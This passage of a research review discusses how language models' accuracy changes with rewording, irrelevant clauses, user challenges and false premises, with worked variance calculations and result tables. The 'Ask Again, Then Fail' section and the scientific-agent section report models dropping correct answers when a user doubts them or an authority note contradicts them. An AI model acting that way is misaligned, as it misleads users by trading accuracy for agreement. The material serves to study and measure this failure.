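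Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest severity level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions. A model that normally gets 90% right would collapse when its accuracy fell below 72%. The stronger models handled the surface changes well. The collapse point also depended on the kind of change, so a single robustness score would hide much of this variation.

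This is good evidence that paraphrasing a question or changing its layout no longer causes large failures on school mathematics in the stronger models. It is less useful for settling the GSM-Symbolic dispute, because Golsefid kept the numbers fixed and the threshold is too coarse to detect a drop of about five points.

A lower score can come from wrong answers or from refusals. A refusal may mean that the new wording made the question look faulty, while a wrong number suggests a mistake in solving it. For questions with a correct answer, Golsefid's score doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, because anything other than the correct number scores 0.

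Another set of questions had no correct answer, so the model was supposed to refuse. A language model judge gave 1 for explicitly rejecting the question, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty, 0.25 for staying on the topic without addressing the problem, and 0 for a confident answer. The models reliably refused when essential information was missing or the question cited invented evidence. When the question rested on an impossible premise, the models, even the strongest, tended to calculate an answer anyway. These changes alter the logic of the question, so they test something different from paraphrase, but they show that a model can be robust to new wording and still fail to reject a question that makes no sense.

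Golsefid contrasts this approach with the Robust Reasoning Benchmark by Golikov and colleagues (2026), which disguises questions with ciphers and reversed text at a single level of severity. A model may fail on these questions because it can't decode them. GPT-4, for example, failed on most shift ciphers.

### Separating wording from sampling

A researcher who repeats each wording several times can estimate how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from sampling. Suppose a model attempts one question in four wordings, 20 times each, and gets 18, 14, 16 and 8 right. The success rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, and their variance is 0.047. Some of this would arise even if the wordings were equivalent, because 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of each rate. The expected contribution from sampling is

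average over wordings of p̂ × (1 − p̂) / (R − 1)

where p̂ is the observed success rate and R is the number of attempts per wording. Here this is 0.175/19, or 0.009, which leaves about 0.037 for the true effect of wording. The variance of a single attempt with a given wording is about 0.184, so wording accounts for roughly 17% of the variance between attempts at this question.

A wording can also affect many questions at once. Researchers can measure this with a crossed design, in which every question appears in every wording or format. The score for question q in wording w on attempt r is then

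score = overall average + Q_q + W_w + (QW)_qw + ε_qwr

Q_q is the effect of the question, W_w is the effect of the wording across all questions, and (QW)_qw is the additional effect of that wording on that question. The last term, ε_qwr, is sampling noise. If all four are random and independent, the variance of the average score is

σ²_Q / N_Q + σ²_W / N_W + σ²_QW / (N_Q × N_W) + σ²_ε / (N_Q × N_W × R)

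where N_Q is the number of questions and N_W the number of wordings. More questions reduce every term except the second, which shrinks only if the researcher uses more wordings.

In an example with invented numbers, the four variances are 0.08 for questions, 0.002 for wordings, 0.02 for their combination and 0.10 for sampling. A test of 1,000 questions in a single wording has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording, even though wording accounts for only 1% of the variance of a single answer. A test of 100 questions, each in ten wordings, also needs 1,000 answers, but its standard error is 3.3 points.

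Each template in GSM-Symbolic has its own versions, so the names and numbers don't form a crossed design. The seventh version of one question is unrelated to the seventh version of another, which makes the grouping into 50 sets arbitrary. With 400 templates instead of 100, the spread in accuracy between sets would have been about half as large, even if the models had been just as sensitive to names and numbers.

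Długosz and colleagues tested every question in each of five prompt formats. Across the formats, average accuracy on the new versions of the questions had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and only 3 for Phi-3.5-mini. The effect of wording therefore depends heavily on the model, though the formats that required Python also changed the method of calculation.

A crossed design can also give some evidence about why accuracy changes. If a model has memorized particular questions from its training data, rewording should lower accuracy on only those questions, which would increase σ²_QW. If it has trouble with a certain layout, accuracy should fall on nearly all questions in that layout, which would increase σ²_W. The mixed-effects model that Długosz and colleagues fitted can't separate these cases, because it assumes that changing from the original to the new version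 shifts the log-odds equally for every template.

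## What irrelevant and misleading text does to answers

Researchers can also add text to a question without changing the rest of it. If someone asks what 12 pens cost at three for £2 and mentions that five of them are blue, the answer is still £8. Irrelevant text like this is called a distractor. Other additions mislead more directly, by suggesting a wrong answer ("I think it's £18"), casting doubt on a correct one ("Are you sure?") or stating something false, such as that 12 isn't divisible by three.

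### Noise or a new modal answer

Added text can lower accuracy by making a model's answers more scattered or by drawing the model towards a particular wrong answer. Majority voting can recover the correct answer only if it is still the model's most common answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.8 and one wrong answer with probability 0.1. Ten other wrong answers have 0.01 each. A distractor then lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.4. In one case the lost 0.4 is spread over 40 new wrong answers, and in the other it all goes to the wrong answer that already had 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and ties are broken at random.)

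| | No distractor | Loss spread out | Loss on one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Most common wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two attempts agree | 65% | 18% | 41% |
| Vote is correct with 3 attempts | 92% | 49% | 40% |
| Vote is correct with 25 attempts | practically 100% | 99% | 30% |
| Vote is correct with unlimited attempts | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A single attempt is right 40% of the time in both cases, so accuracy alone can't tell them apart.

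A researcher can measure the pull towards an answer a directly:

shift towards a = p(a | prompt with the added text) − p(a | original prompt)

The shift for the most common wrong answer is 0 when the loss is spread out and 0.4 when it falls on one answer. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for instructions. It compares how often small models label two sentences as contradictory under a neutral prompt and under one that emphasises contradictions. The main experiments on distractors and misleading text report accuracy instead, but some contain indirect evidence about the shift.

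### Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy dropped sharply. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* introduced a similar test, GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause to each question that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The table compares average accuracy, in percent, on the paper's ordinary generated questions and on the questions with an added clause.

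| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

These losses are far larger than those from new names and numbers. The two reasoning models kept more of their accuracy than the small open models, but o1-mini still lost 28 points and o1-preview lost 15.

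In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3 and plans to donate some of each. The loaves cost $60 more than the muffins, but o1-mini and o1-preview subtracted the donated items and answered $39.

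When two models give the same wrong answer using the numbers in the added clause, the clause probably made that answer more likely, and random slips are an unlikely cause. But the researchers selected these examples and didn't report how often each wrong answer occurred. The question about donations is also ambiguous, because a reader could reasonably think the donated items should be left out.

### A graduate economics exam

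Akimitsu tested much newer models on harder problems, using 60 graduate microeconomics problems that each had one verified answer. Half of the versions included a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. The problems had a median length of 226 words, and the red herring added a median of 37. Half of the versions also ended with a request for a complete explanation.

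Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each answered all four versions of every problem in five waves, without access to their earlier answers. This produced 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of them, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

The red herring lowered accuracy from 58.7% to about 46%, a loss of 12.3 percentage points (standard error 2.7), or about a fifth of the accuracy on the clean versions. Akimitsu describes the loss as about a quarter of the models' accuracy, but that compares it with an average that includes the red-herring versions. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, and the most affected model lost 27.3 points.

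Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the red herring, so it did not detectably reduce the accuracy lost to the red herring. That loss also differed little between kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Number | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, red herring | Loss in points | Loss as share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
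| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the differences in points are well within chance. The last column makes this less certain, since models that reason by default lost about one in six of their correct answers, while those without a reasoning mode lost nearly one in three. The fairer comparison depends on whether a distractor should lower a strong model's score by as many points as a weak model's, or remove the same share of each model's correct answers.

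In the economics exam, the models' wrong answers usually followed from their written reasoning, so someone who checked only whether the argument was consistent would miss the mistake. Among answers with a requested explanation, the share whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as accuracy did. But the share of final answers that followed from the reasoning shown hardly changed, at 85.9% and 84.6%. Turpin and colleagues described a related problem in 2023, in which a prompt could bias a model towards a wrong answer without the model's explanation mentioning the bias.

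The paper's title also claims that the models were more confident. The evidence is a separate test in which they rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10. They rated the red-herring versions 0.18 points easier on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The red herring lowered scores most on problems that a model had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the red herring, so their scores on those problems could not fall. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the trend was no longer significant.

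### Whether the red herring made errors repeat

The five waves provide some evidence about whether the red herring made a model's answers vary more or changed its most common answer. Akimitsu's consistency score is 1 if a model gives the same answer in all five waves, and it falls by 0.2 each time the answer changes from one wave to the next. With the red herring, the score fell by 0.015 for models that reason by default, but rose by about 0.009 for those that can reason but don't by default and by 0.017 for those without a reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that a model without a reasoning mode settles on one wrong answer, while a reasoning model changes its answer between waves.

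The difference between the kinds of model is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but very small. A fall of 0.015 means one extra change of answer in about 13 sets of five attempts. The score also counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often wrong answers repeat. Sampling settings may explain some of the difference. Akimitsu set the temperature to zero throughout, but that setting has no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1, which still sample at random.

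The small overall change in the score is more informative. If the red herring had turned a stable correct answer into five different answers, one per wave, in 12% of cases, the score would have fallen by 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.10. Instead it fell by 0.009 when the prompt asked for an explanation and rose by 0.007 when it didn't. In most cases, then, the red herring must have replaced one stable answer with another, and a vote among the five waves would have recovered little of the lost accuracy. However, most answers are stable at temperature zero anyway. Repeated attempts at a normal temperature might show that the correct answer was still a close second, or even the most common one.

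This result doesn't contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers repeat more often, because Akimitsu measured the effect of adding a red herring, not the effect of turning on reasoning.

### Doubts and suggested answers in a follow-up

A user can also mislead a model after it has answered. In *Ask Again, Then Fail*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this by challenging only correct answers, with three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "I don't agree with you. Think again.", and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

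In such an experiment, ordinary variation between attempts can only lower accuracy. The researchers therefore repeated three of the tests at a temperature of zero or nearly zero. For each benchmark, they chose a follow-up that had lowered accuracy especially sharply. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Coin Flip of questions about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, and MultiArith of arithmetic problems. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model lost.

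| Model | StrategyQA, "Are you sure?" | Coin Flip, disagreement | MultiArith, wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 70% | 88% | 67% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 61% | 5% | 92% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31% | 98% | 86% |

When the user challenged its correct answers, ChatGPT kept only 30% of them on StrategyQA and 12% on Coin Flip. Both use yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would have kept about half. Unless many of the new replies weren't answers at all, the challenge pushed the model towards the opposite answer rather than just adding noise, so repeating the same conversation and taking a majority vote would not help. The user could avoid the problem by voting on answers given before the challenge.

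The effect varies a great deal with the settings. At its usual temperature of 0.4, PaLM 2 lost only 6% of its accuracy on StrategyQA, compared with 61% at a temperature of zero. The researchers found no clear pattern in the effect of temperature.

A Bayesian might sometimes be right to give in. Suppose users challenge 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A challenge then triples the odds that the answer is wrong. A model that was 80% sure should now be 57% sure and keep its answer. One that was 67% sure should drop to 40% and, on a yes-or-no question, switch. (These figures are invented.)

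Treating the user's suggestion as evidence can't easily explain the results on MultiArith, where ChatGPT initially got 96.7% right. If its confidence matched its accuracy, the odds that a typical answer was right were 29 to 1. An ideal Bayesian would abandon that answer only if the user's suggestion were more than 29 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. Yet ChatGPT lost two thirds of its accuracy after the suggestions. It might instead have inferred that its task was to agree with the user, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

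All three models are now very old. GPT-4 also wavered in further tests. Training Vicuna on examples of holding firm reduced its tendency to change correct answers by an average of 32%, so the behaviour depends at least partly on training. A study of scientific agents tested newer models, including under pressure from supposed experts.

### False premises and misleading advice in scientific work

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, where later turns depend on earlier results. They applied 13 kinds of perturbation to these conversations and ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, three times on the clean and perturbed versions. An answer counted as correct only if the final result matched the reference and the reasoning was valid.

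The table groups the perturbations by the stage of work they affect. Progress is the share of turns in which the agent completed its subtask and supplied what the next step needed.

| Stage | Examples of perturbations | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Average loss of progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Different units, missing conditions | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Processing evidence | False premises, faulty data | 21.7 | 1.2 |
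| Reasoning | Contradictory results, wrong methods | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Forming a conclusion | Pressure from authority, omitted uncertainty | 31.5 | 17.5 |

When given false or faulty evidence, the agents usually continued the task as if nothing were wrong, much as models did when given Golsefid's impossible premises.

Models that scored higher on the clean problems were not always more robust. The table shows the results when Lyu and colleagues added a false scientific premise, such as the claim that a catalyst changes a reaction's equilibrium constant.

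| Model | Accuracy, clean | Loss in points | Accuracy, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 31.1 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 21.3 | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 16.9 | 72.2% |

GPT-5.6 was the most accurate of the three models on clean problems and the least accurate on problems with a false premise. But it lost slightly less accuracy than the other two when the perturbation affected the conclusion, so these figures don't show that stronger models are generally more fragile.

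In one example of pressure from authority, an agent correctly calculated that a journey to Mars takes 259 days, which is half the period of the spacecraft's orbit. A note then said that a panel of senior experts accepted the full period as the duration, but gave no new calculation. The agent changed its answer to 519 days. In another example, a note suggested using Pythagoras' theorem on a triangle that wasn't right-angled. The agent followed the suggestion and found no solutions instead of five. Misleading advice of this kind lowered accuracy by about 45 points on average.

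In both examples, the misleading text leads directly to the agent's wrong answer. The agent would therefore probably give the same wrong answer on repeated attempts, but Lyu and colleagues report average accuracy over their three runs, not how often wrong answers agreed.

Some of the largest losses may be poor evidence about robustness. In an example of a contradictory result, the prompt gave a wrong value for an earlier calculation and told the agent to use "the recorded component". The agent followed this instruction, which is an error only if it should have refused. The largest loss, 88 points, came from a perturbation that confuses correlation with causation. In its example, the clean question is whether a result is causal "or only associative", and the changed question is what causal effect it demonstrates. The change therefore adds a false presupposition and also removes a reminder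 to show the caution that the grader rewards.

Misleading advice about method also did more harm when it came late in the conversation, lowering scores by about 37 points, compared with about 31 when it came early. Accumulating errors alone would not explain this, because more steps depend on early advice, so it should do more harm. Lyu and colleagues suggest that agents have fewer chances to correct a late mistake. But agents rarely corrected errors that spread beyond the turn where they began. 83% of these were still present at the end, much like a chain that enters a faulty state and seldom recovers.

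### Three explanations for the effect of added text

On the Bayesian view, added text is evidence about what the user wants. School problems rarely include unnecessary numbers. If 95% of the numbers in them matter, the odds that a new one matters start at 19 to 1, and a reader should ignore it only if the wording is strong enough evidence to outweigh those odds. Raju and Netrapalli's theory, which attributes errors to noise in attention, predicts that longer additions do more damage. On the text-frequency view, a phrase in the distractor triggers a calculation that often follows that phrase in the training text.

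All three explanations predict that a red herring will lower accuracy, so Akimitsu's main result isn't evidence for one over the others. Even the size of the loss is consistent with attention noise. If the noise grew with the length of the whole question, the simplest version of Raju and Netrapalli's formula (q = 2) would predict that making a question 16% longer lowers accuracy from 58.7% to about 48%, close to the observed 46%. Akimitsu did not compare the red herrings with unrelated passages of the same length, which would have shown how much of the loss came from length alone.

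Akimitsu also argues that a red herring shows whether a model is recalling a familiar pattern or working out an answer. But a model that works out its answer can still use a passage that looks relevant, just as a student might, so a loss of accuracy isn't evidence of recall.

The content of the distractor provides a better test. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) grouped distractors by their similarity to the question and found that more similar ones lowered accuracy more and led to longer chains of thought. Longer distractors did not lead to longer chains. A Bayesian reader should take more notice of text that resembles the question. Attention noise that depends only on length can't explain the effect of similarity, but it could if stray attention went mainly to similar text. In the economics exam, by contrast, the red herring didn't make models write more, perhaps because it was a short part of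 the problem rather than a separate document.

Wrong answers that use the distractor are harder to attribute to noise. If stray attention only disturbed the calculation, we would expect answers such as 191 or 180 kiwis, not exactly the total minus five. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) provides broader evidence from models that process images as well as text. Their wrong answers mentioned irrelevant visual cues much more often than their correct answers did, and often treated the cues as evidence. This is a correlation, so some models may have mentioned a cue because their reasoning had already gone wrong. Models trained for reasoning generally mentioned the cues more than the models they were built from.

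Repeated wrong answers alone don't rule out attention noise, since Raju and Netrapalli's formula also implies them. Researchers need to know which wrong answer a model repeats and whether it follows from the added text.

Examples in the prompt can help separate the Bayesian explanation from the text-frequency one. If a model treats a clause as relevant because clauses usually are, it should do so less after seeing solutions that ignore irrelevant clauses. In the GSM-NoOp experiments, models saw eight such solutions to other questions. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. An ideal Bayesian should have learned something from those examples, so under the Bayesian view the failure has to be pretraining error.

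A second test gave models eight solved versions of the same question without the added clause. They again failed to recover most of the lost accuracy, although a few weaker models improved considerably. The researchers expected these examples to show that the clause was irrelevant. A Bayesian could instead conclude that the clause was relevant, since every number in the examples mattered and only the new clause sets the last question apart.

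The GSM-NoOp researchers also noticed that models often treated the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. This fits the text-frequency view well, because school problems about discounts nearly always require multiplication. But the observation comes from selected answers by 2024 models, and later training can change how models handle distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, a method called RARE reduced the number of distracted chains of thought during training and led to higher accuracy than rewarding correct final answers alone.
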